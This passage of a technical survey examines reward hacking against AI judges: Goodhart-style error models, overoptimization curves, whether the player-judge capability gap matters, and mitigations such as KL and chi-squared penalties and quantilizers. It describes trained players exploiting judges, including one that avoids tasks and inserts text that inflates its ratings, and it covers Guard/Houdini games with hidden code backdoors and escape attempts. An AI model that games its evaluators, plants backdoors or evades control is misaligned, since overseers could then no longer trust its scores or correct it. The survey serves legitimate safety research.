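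Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and they give an example of how much this matters. Suppose quality is standard normal and the error is normal with a variance of 4. If the two are independent, expected quality is one fifth of the score, so it rises without limit as the score rises. If the error is then removed from all answers whose quality is above 1 or below −1, the judge becomes more accurate, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Expected quality then approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, expected quality no longer rises indefinitely, even though every error is light-tailed.

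Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two forms of dependence. If quality and error are jointly normal, dependence changes how fast quality rises but not the general pattern. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Expected quality at score s is then

s × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This relationship is a straight line, so if higher scores go with better answers in the ordinary range, they also do at the extremes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the result benign because quality keeps rising even as the correlation between score and quality among top-scoring answers approaches zero.

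In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors occur mostly on bad answers. Quality has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. Strong selection therefore produces answers far worse than unselected ones, which cannot happen when errors are independent of quality. If the tail is somewhat lighter, shrinking with the cube of the error instead of the square, the average quality of answers scoring above 100 falls to about 0.000001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme case, in which errors average zero at every level of quality but have the heaviest tails among the worst answers. In that case, expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

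### Judges that accept or reject

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers cannot give extreme scores, so heavy tails are not the problem. Keeping only the answers it accepts usually helps. In Zhou's example, the judge accepts 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so filtering this way raises accuracy from 0.21 to 0.28. If these rates hold for every problem, filtering raises accuracy on every problem that the player gets right only some of the time.

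Accuracy collapses only if the player moves towards different wrong answers that the judge accepts more readily than correct ones. These can be rare at first. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 answers are wrong but contain a feature that makes the judge accept them every time. The judge accepts 64.7% of the other wrong answers, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 65.1%. As a crude model of training, suppose that in each round the player writes each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepted it in the previous round.

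| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong answers | Wrong answers the judge always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 78.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 28.1% | 70.8% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 93.0% | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

For the first 16 rounds, training mostly replaces ordinary wrong answers with correct ones, and the judge looks excellent. After that, the special wrong answers gradually displace the correct ones, because the judge accepts 100% of them and only 96.4% of correct answers. If it accepted the special wrong answers only 95% of the time, accuracy would eventually approach 100%.

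Where training ends up therefore depends on whether the player can reach some kind of wrong answer that beats correct ones, not on the average false-positive rate. A judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers can be safe when one that accepts 1% is not, if only the second accepts a wrong answer that beats correct ones. Wang's smaller player moved in the dangerous direction, as its false-positive rate against a fixed judge rose from 0.27 to 0.86.

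### Overoptimization curves

The classic measurements of overoptimization date from 2022, when language models were much weaker than they are now. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how true quality changes as training raises a score. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model made between pairs of answers. They then optimized players based on GPT-3 against the smaller judges and tracked the gold score.

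They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the player writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the player itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original player. The gold score, which starts at 0, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

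The coefficients α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α is the early gain and β is how quickly errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, with a gold score of 1.25. Reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The curve returns to 0 at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers. A developer who used best-of-n against this judge would lose some quality by sampling too many answers, but would hardly ever end up below the starting level.

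For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. The score returns to 0 at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. Training can continue for as long as the developer allows, so reaching this divergence is easier than drawing 200 billion samples.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. If β is above zero, both curves eventually fall without limit, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

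The paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors would let the gold score rise indefinitely. Larger judges had a smaller β, which fits with their staying reliable over a wider range of answers. More training data for the judge also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers also compared two sizes of player, which bears on the role of the capability gap.

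The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, yet earlier experiments found it. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, so that the features that earned undeserved points also made the answers worse. Another possibility is that those judges had heavy-tailed errors.

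Adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates its judge, was probably absent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered their models too weak for it, and warned that the curves might break down once models were capable of it. The gold model also had the same architecture as the smaller judges, so the judges' errors measured against it may differ from the errors a judge would show against real human ratings.

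### At most one turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It covers best-of-n and some related methods that sample several answers and use the judge's scores to choose one. Although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it allows quality to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

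For best-of-n, the effect of stronger selection depends on how quality varies with the score among the original player's answers. If quality rises with the score at both the bottom and the top of the range, stronger selection always helps. If quality rises at the bottom but falls at the top, stronger selection helps up to a point and then does harm. The theorem shows that if the quality of the selected answer first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, it won't recover with still stronger selection, but this doesn't mean that reward hacking must happen.

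Even this result needs an extra condition, because the paper states it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. As a counterexample, let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let its true quality be 0.361u − 0.641u² + 0.333u³. Under best-of-n, expected quality then rises until about n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and rises again. The changes are tiny, but there are two turning points. The result does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

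Strong selection can land on errors even when they affect few answers. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower rewards. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5%, favoring the highest-scoring answer less strongly improved the true reward by about 10% once roughly 50 answers were sampled. With 50 samples, the highest-scoring answer falls in the unreliable 5% about 92% of the time. The researchers put the errors where selection would find them, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have errors there. They also trained small judges to imitate a larger one. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as selection strengthened, while in others the judge's scores conflicted with true quality throughout.

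### A geometric explanation

Quality can also rise and then fall without any noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. It represents each player as a point whose coordinates are how often the player takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible players form a solid with flat faces. The score and true quality each increase steadily in a fixed direction through this solid, and the two directions usually differ.

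Training moves the player in the direction that raises the score fastest. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction that raises true quality fastest, true quality also rises at first. Eventually, the player reaches a face of the solid and can't go further in the same direction. It then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the score, which may lower true quality.

Suppose an answer has room for 10 points of clarity and accuracy combined. True quality is clarity plus twice the accuracy, but the judge's score is accuracy plus twice the clarity. Starting from 0 on both, the player adds two points of clarity for every point of accuracy, until it runs out of room with 6.67 points of clarity and 3.33 of accuracy. The player can still raise its score by replacing accuracy with clarity, so it ends with 10 points of clarity and none of accuracy. This replacement raises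 the score from 16.7 to 20 but lowers true quality from 13.3 to 10. The answer is still much better than at the start, but half as good as the best possible one, which would have 10 points of accuracy and a true quality of 20.

According to this account, the decline becomes more likely as training goes on, because each new face can turn the player in a worse direction. It is less likely if the score and true quality point in similar directions. Karwowski and colleagues tested many environments with proxy rewards at varying distances from the true reward, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage isn't an estimate for language models, because it comes from small simulations, such as agents moving around a grid, and depends on which rewards the researchers sampled. But the experiments do show that strong optimization of an imperfect score often ends without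 such a decline.

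## Whether the capability gap is what matters

The third premise of the argument is that a wider capability gap puts more of the judge's errors within the player's reach. There are at least three hypotheses about what the gap does:

- Threshold: exploitation stays mild until the player is far enough ahead of the judge, then gets much worse.
- Gradual decline: every increase in the player's lead makes exploitation somewhat worse.
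- Judge quality: exploitation depends on how good the judge is, whoever the player is.

They make different predictions about what happens when developers change the player, the judge or both.

| Change | Threshold | Gradual decline | Judge quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player, same judge | Little change, then a sudden worsening | Steady worsening | No change |
| Stronger judge, same player | Less exploitation, if the gap crosses the threshold | Less exploitation | Less exploitation |
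| Both stronger, same gap | No change | No change | Less exploitation |

An experiment that changes only the judge therefore can't distinguish between the three hypotheses. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge sped up exploitation, which is consistent with all three. The informative experiments change the player, or change both models while keeping the gap constant.

### How a gap could hurt or help

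A judge that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with the player's, but otherwise it has to go by how plausible the answer looks. Suppose a judge can solve 60 of 100 problems and rejects every wrong answer to those, but accepts any answer to the other 40. A weak player solves 30 of the 60 easier problems and none of the harder ones. It gives 70 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 40 of them, or 57%. A stronger player solves all 60 easier problems and 15 of the harder ones. It gives only 25 wrong answers, but the judge accepts all of them.

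The stronger player has a higher false-positive rate because its remaining mistakes are the ones the judge can't catch. But the judge accepts fewer wrong answers from it, 25 compared with 40 from the weaker player, because the stronger player makes fewer mistakes overall.

A judge that accepts every answer doesn't by itself make the player worse, because equal scores produce no update. The harm starts when the judge prefers some answers for a bad reason, such as a confident tone. Training then favors confident answers whether or not they are right. The stronger player could lose up to 15 correct answers on the hard problems this way, while the weak player has none to lose.

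A more capable player might also predict how the judge will react and tailor its answers to that. But FAR.AI pointed out that training can find a judge's weaknesses without such predictions. Strong Go programs have lost to much weaker opponents that exploited one blind spot, so a player can beat a judge without being more capable overall.

### A model of oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini. The Houdini, usually the more capable model, tries to get past the Guard. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

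P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

At equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if the Houdini leads by 200 points, and 9% if the Houdini leads by 400. This formula has no sharp threshold, because the rating difference has to shift by about 760 points for the Guard's chance of winning to fall from 90% to 10%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect skill at a game to be flat while models are too weak to play, then rise linearly with general ability, then flatten again once models play as well as possible.

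They tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win from there. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once models had found the best strategy.

If a player's skill at fooling the judge has reached its upper plateau, making the player more capable widens the capability gap but doesn't help it fool the judge more often.

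Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four games that resemble oversight. The table shows how performance in each role changed with general ability, and the estimated chance that the Guard succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of the Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers, who vote on whom to eliminate | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
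| Debate | Argues an assigned side of a question, with the Guard as judge | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that the Guard inspects | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape a company's control in a story told by a third model | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is not a success. All four figures are extrapolations, since the general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10% depends on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

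The estimates also allow for nested oversight, in which a Guard approves a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game itself, and that one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Oversight then succeeds 15% of the time with one step, 18% with two (43% for each step), and 16% with three. The table assumes the best number of steps, so a single fixed judge would do no better than the table's figures and might do worse.

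Although the model describes oversight across a gap, it doesn't always make the gap decisive. Let g be the Guard's general rating and D the Houdini's lead over it. Let m and n be the number of points of skill that one point of general ability adds for Guards and Houdinis. Where both roles are on the straight part of their curves, the Guard's advantage in the game is

a constant + (m − n) × g − n × D.

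If m and n are equal, only the gap matters. If n is zero, only the Guard's ability matters, as the judge-quality hypothesis predicts. In Debate and Wargames, n was close to zero. A weaker Guard did worse, but a stronger Houdini did hardly any better.

Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code, the game that appears to give the clearest evidence for the gap, because they built working backdoors more often. A working backdoor passes the program's normal tests and gives a wrong output on a chosen input, and a Houdini could lose by failing to build one. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

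The main limitation for the argument about training is that nobody trained the Houdinis against the Guards. The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to deceive, argue or escape. The results therefore show how well models fool each other when asked to, but not what happens after thousands of updates that reward success. Engels and colleagues suggest testing their model next in training on human feedback.

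### Early evidence for a threshold

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from the 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately flawed rewards, discussed earlier. They varied their agents' capability by changing the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how much noise there was in its observations and how long it trained. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In some settings, the agent switched to a different kind of behavior at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

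These results show that a more capable agent can do more harm with the same flawed reward, which counts against the strict form of the judge-quality hypothesis. But the researchers specified the rewards, so there was no judge whose ability could be compared with the agent's. The results therefore don't show whether a threshold in the agent's capability would move if a better judge replaced a worse one. Pan and colleagues also counted longer training as greater capability, although it is closer to optimization pressure.

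### Larger players against the same judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained players of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same judges. True quality, as measured by their gold model, peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both players. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also almost the same, and they treat this gap as a sign of how far the player exploits the judge. They had expected the larger player to exploit a judge faster.

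One judge had 12 million parameters, so the players were 100 and 500 times larger. Another had 3 billion, so it was larger than one player and smaller than the other. The results were similar with both judges, with no sign of a change once the player was larger than the judge.

The larger player gained less from training because its answers were already better at the start. It also changed less over the same number of training steps. One possible explanation the researchers consider is that this kind of training mostly reweights the answers a player already tends to give. A larger player would then start with better answers without optimizing any harder against the judge.

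The comparison covers only two players, and the researchers call it brief. Parameter counts are also a rough guide to ability, because the judges had trained for exactly this task. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger player, so the experiment would not have detected any quality or faults in that player's answers that a model of that size couldn't recognize.

### An experiment that separates gap and judge

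To separate the two explanations, Wang tested 12 pairings of the two players (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo model families. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and only one was smaller than its player. Wang ran each pairing two to four times, always without a KL penalty.

The player's accuracy, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairs. The judge accepted more answers by the end of training in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded this. However, the judge may not be why the smaller player failed to improve, since its accuracy rose by only 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059) when Wang used the answer key to reward it instead. The judge did contribute to the collapses in accuracy. After 150 steps, the smaller player's accuracy was still 0.32 with the answer key but had fallen to 0.02 with the worst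 judge.

Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% afterwards, the rate has risen by 40 points out of a possible 80, so the depth is 0.5. A depth of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang averaged the depth over steps 101 to 150.

Across the 12 pairs, exploitation was shallower where the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The rank correlation between depth of exploitation and the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the player was only −0.30 (95% interval −0.80 to 0.34), so the data are compatible with no relationship.

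This is evidence that the judge's quality matters more than the gap, but it isn't decisive. With only 12 pairs, the difference between the two correlations could be zero. The two measures are also closely related, because Wang calculates the judge's lead by subtracting the same number for every judge of a given player. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because several pairs share a player or a judge.

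Wang also planned two direct comparisons before running the relevant experiments. In one, the smaller player faced a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger player faced a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion judge had the greater lead over its player (2.40 against 1.49 on Wang's scale), so if the capability gap were what mattered, its player should have taken at least as long to exploit it. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3-billion judge and about 90 with the 7-billion judge. The final depth was also greater with the 3-billion judge, at 0.82 against 0.41.

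The ratio of 3.5 probably exaggerates the difference, because a depth of 0.5 is just above the level where exploitation of the 7-billion-parameter judge tended to stop. At a depth of 0.3, which Wang prefers, the ratio is 2.6. The other planned comparison supported the same conclusion. The judge with the greater lead was exploited 1.9 times sooner at a depth of 0.5.

### The same judge with two players

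The most direct way to test whether the gap matters in Wang's data is to compare the two players under the same judge. For the four judges that scored both players, the table shows the share of each player's wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and in steps 101 to 150. The acceptance threshold is set so that the judge initially accepted 80% of that player's correct answers.

| Judge | Smaller player, before | Larger player, before | Smaller player, late in training | Larger player, late in training |
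|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Before training, all four judges accepted more of the larger player's wrong answers. This fits the idea that a more capable player makes mistakes that are harder to spot. But the difference mostly disappeared during training. By the end, only one judge still accepted the larger player's wrong answers at a clearly higher rate. Part of that remaining difference comes from correct answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and correcting for them lowers the 0.54 to about 0.50.

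The larger player was not consistently faster at exploiting the judges either. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, it reached a depth of 0.5 about twice as fast as the smaller player, but the two reached 0.3 at about the same time. Against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger player took about 30% longer to reach 0.3 than the smaller one.

### What makes a judge hard to exploit

The judge's quality may matter most, but size is only a partial guide to it. Within each of the three model families, exploitation was shallower with the larger judge. Judges of similar size from different families still differed a great deal. With the smaller player, exploitation reached a depth of 0.37 against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 against the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 against the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

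The AUC predicts the depth of exploitation somewhat better. It correctly ranked three judges whose results Wang had not yet seen, although a random ranking would be correct one time in six. There are also exceptions. Against the larger player, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, about 0.70, but exploitation reached a depth of 0.98 with the first and 0.80 with the second.

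That 0.6-billion-parameter judge was the only one smaller than its player. It could solve 58.5% of the test problems, against 61% for the player, so the two were about equally able. There was no sign that it was exploited faster or more heavily than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge of similar AUC. But exploitation of the larger judge had reached 0.965, which left almost no room for the smaller one to be exploited more. The small judge also came from a newer generation of models than the player, which could have affected the outcome. Wang had stated in advance that results from this pair couldn't show which of the two explanations was right.

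Wang mentions two other studies of judge quality. Raychev and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on creative writing and found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was far larger than the player. A conference rejected that paper, so its finding deserves some caution. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that players could still exploit more accurate judges of mathematical answers, especially judges with additional training for the task. Wang therefore limits the result about AUC to general-purpose models that judge without such training.

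The same caution applies to Wang's own paper, which covers one kind of problem, one prompt and one training recipe, using models far smaller than those in commercial use. According to its disclosure, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the text under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures.

### A small player that misled much stronger judges

A player can exploit a judge without being more capable than it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, as their standard of true quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three players of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

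Every player eventually exploited its judge when the judge gave a score immediately. The judge's score stayed high while the player's marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened even with a judge of 14 billion parameters, which was larger than all three players. With larger judges, the marks peaked higher and declined later, but the decline still occurred.

Other judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, which they had learned by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Players trained against these judges received steadily higher marks from gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the best-scoring player, an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that led judges to rate the answer highly. Changing the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not stop it from overrating these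 answers.

The same player also misled OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in its training. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the player's answers better than those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. That score placed the player above several far more capable models, including Gemini 2.5.

The player found these weaknesses by training against a small judge that imitated one of the stronger judges, not by testing the stronger judges directly. What worked on the small judge also worked on the stronger ones. When Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter judge without imitation, it still agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well on ordinary answers, but players that learned to exploit it no longer got high marks from gpt-oss-120b. The imitating judge may therefore have picked up the larger model's weaknesses along with its reasoning.

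The other two players did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the original models. Such differences make it risky to predict exploitation from the size of the capability gap alone.

The experiment also shows how easily one could mistake a threshold in training for a threshold in capability. The marks that gpt-oss-120b gave the players rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. The judge and the size of the players stayed the same, and only the amount of training changed. A developer who stopped after 500 steps might therefore have concluded that the judge was safe to use with a player of this size.

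Agreement with the standard on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to whether a judge was safe from exploitation. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Players exploited both, but in different ways. This complicates the judge-quality hypothesis, because a test on ordinary answers may not measure how well a judge handles the unusual answers that training produces, which is the quality that matters.

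### The gap that matters most remains untested

These experiments undermine the idea that a judge is safe if it is more capable than the player. They give less reason to reject the third premise, because few of them put the player far ahead of the judge. Wang's problems were grade-school arithmetic, which most of the judges could probably solve themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's players were hundreds of times larger than one of their judges, but the gold model that measured quality was no larger than the bigger player. Engels and colleagues studied wider differences in ability but did not train the players. Kenton and colleagues trained a player against a weaker judge, but varied the judge's strength, not the player's.

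None of these studies trained a series of increasingly capable players against one fixed judge on problems that the judge could not solve but that had a reliable answer key. The capability gap would be most likely to matter on such problems. Plotting true quality against player capability would show whether the harm stays level, grows steadily or jumps. Each player would need similar optimization pressure and enough training to reveal a late change like the one Liu and colleagues saw.

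In such an experiment, stronger players would give fewer wrong answers on the same problems and so have fewer to pass off as right, which could hide an effect of the gap. Giving stronger players harder problems would even out accuracy, but it would also make the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers would need to test several judges at each level of difficulty to find out whether the player's lead does any harm beyond what the judge's own weakness explains.

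## Limiting how far the player is optimized

The argument's last premise is that nothing in the training stops exploitation. The simplest reply is that developers can stop optimizing the player before the judge's errors dominate. They have several ways to do this, and for some there are proofs that the damage is limited. Each proof relies on an assumption about the judge or the original player.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

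With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average score minus a weight times the KL divergence from the original player. Marklund and colleagues show that the best player under this objective gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/weight), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large weight therefore leaves the player almost unchanged, and lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers.

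Suppose 50% of a player's answers are good, 49% are poor and 1% are exploits, which are worthless answers that the judge overrates. The judge scores good answers 1, poor answers 0 and exploits 3. The table shows the best player for each weight.

| Weight of the penalty | Good answers | Poor answers | Exploits | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original player | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.53 | 0 |
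| 2 | 61% | 36% | 3% | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 1/2 | 45% | 6% | 49% | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 1/3 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 2.76 | 3.78 |

Under a heavy penalty, optimizing the player mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. As the penalty gets lighter, exploits replace the good answers, but the average score keeps rising.

Early stopping instead limits the number of training steps. It works similarly, because a player trained only briefly has usually not moved far from the original. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much the player learns about its environment.

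### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling limits optimization through the number of answers the judge can choose from. Its KL divergence has a simple formula if no two answers tie. Let u be an answer's rank by score among everything the original player might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Picking the best of n makes an answer of rank u more probable by a factor of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, and the average of ln u over those answers is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

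KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Sampling ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats.

In the example above, the best of five answers is good 92% of the time and an exploit 5% of the time, but the best of 1,000 is almost always an exploit.

Best-of-n also limits each answer to at most n times its original probability. If the original player writes some exploit once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 produces it at most once in a thousand. A KL limit is looser because it restricts only an average across answers. Under a limit of the same 5.9 nats, a trained player could write that exploit about 48% of the time.

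### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design called a quantilizer on this kind of ceiling. MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks the original player's possible actions by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. In the example with 1% exploits, picking from the top half gives 98% good answers and 2% exploits, while picking from the top 1% gives only exploits.

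A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the original player to give any particular answer. So if the original player's answers cause an average hidden loss of c, the quantilizer's answers cause an average loss of at most c/q. If c is 0.0001 and q is 1%, that limit is 0.01. There is no such limit for a player that maximizes the score.

This reasoning requires that hidden losses are never negative, meaning that whatever the explicit goal leaves out can only make things worse. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the original setting for quantilizers. In that setting, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed minimum of true value.

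The guarantee is also useful only if the original player rarely causes large losses. The essay defends a similar assumption for agents that learn from a human teacher, who might forget to penalize some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. A language model's judge may not meet this condition. Before training, about 18% of the smaller player's answers were wrong but accepted by one of Wang's judges. If each of these counts as a loss of 1, picking from the top 10% guarantees only that the average loss is at most 1.8, and the average could not exceed 1 anyway.

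### The chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a penalty based on a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. This is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability of each answer the trained player writes, minus 1. If the trained player writes only the top tenth of its original answers, each becomes ten times more probable, so the chi-squared divergence is 9, while the KL divergence is only ln 10, or about 2.3.

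The guarantee assumes that score and true quality have a known positive correlation, r, over the original player's answers. Let s be the rise in average score and t the rise in average true quality, each in standard deviations of the original player's answers. For any trained player that only writes answers the original could also write,

t ≥ (s − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The score and quality can disagree completely about answers the original player almost never writes, because making those answers common raises the divergence enormously.

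A newer version comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the score, and train the player to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Solving for this worst case gives

t ≥ r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²).

The table compares the two guarantees for normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, when the player writes only its highest-scoring answers.

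| Share of answers kept | Rise in score | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed rise in quality, *Correlated Proxies* | Guaranteed rise in quality, Liu, Sun and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

Both guarantees peak when the player keeps about the top fifth of its answers. If it keeps a smaller share, quality may still be rising, but the correlation no longer proves it. If the correlation were 0.5, neither formula would guarantee any improvement in any row.

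Liu, Sun and Zheng designed their method to improve worst-case rewards, and they report that it did better than the earlier method on this measure in all their test environments. They also found higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This variant would suit a judge whose rubric lists the right criteria but may weigh them wrongly.

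### Heavy tails and long tasks

The chi-squared penalty also answers the objection from Kwa and colleagues that heavy-tailed errors can defeat any KL limit. The two players in the earlier example of this problem had tiny KL divergences but chi-squared divergences of about 90,000 and 90 million. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty would subtract about 230 points from the first player's score, which had gained about 15 points.

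The guarantee requires score and quality to have finite variances, because otherwise their correlation is undefined, so it doesn't cover the heaviest tails. Still, heavy tails are a problem for one way of measuring distance rather than for limits in general.

The two penalties performed about equally well in a language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one acted as the judge. The original player's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best weight for each penalty instead raised it slightly, to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference between the two penalties' results is smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

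Limiting how far each decision moves from the original may not be enough in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, a controller can stay close to the original controller in each decision, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the decisions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the original controller's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on how often the controller reached each situation and took each action raised the reward to −47.6. Training on the true reward itself gave −43.4. The two kinds of limit are the same for a language model that writes a single answer, but not for one that acts over many steps.

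### How much optimization a judge's data can support

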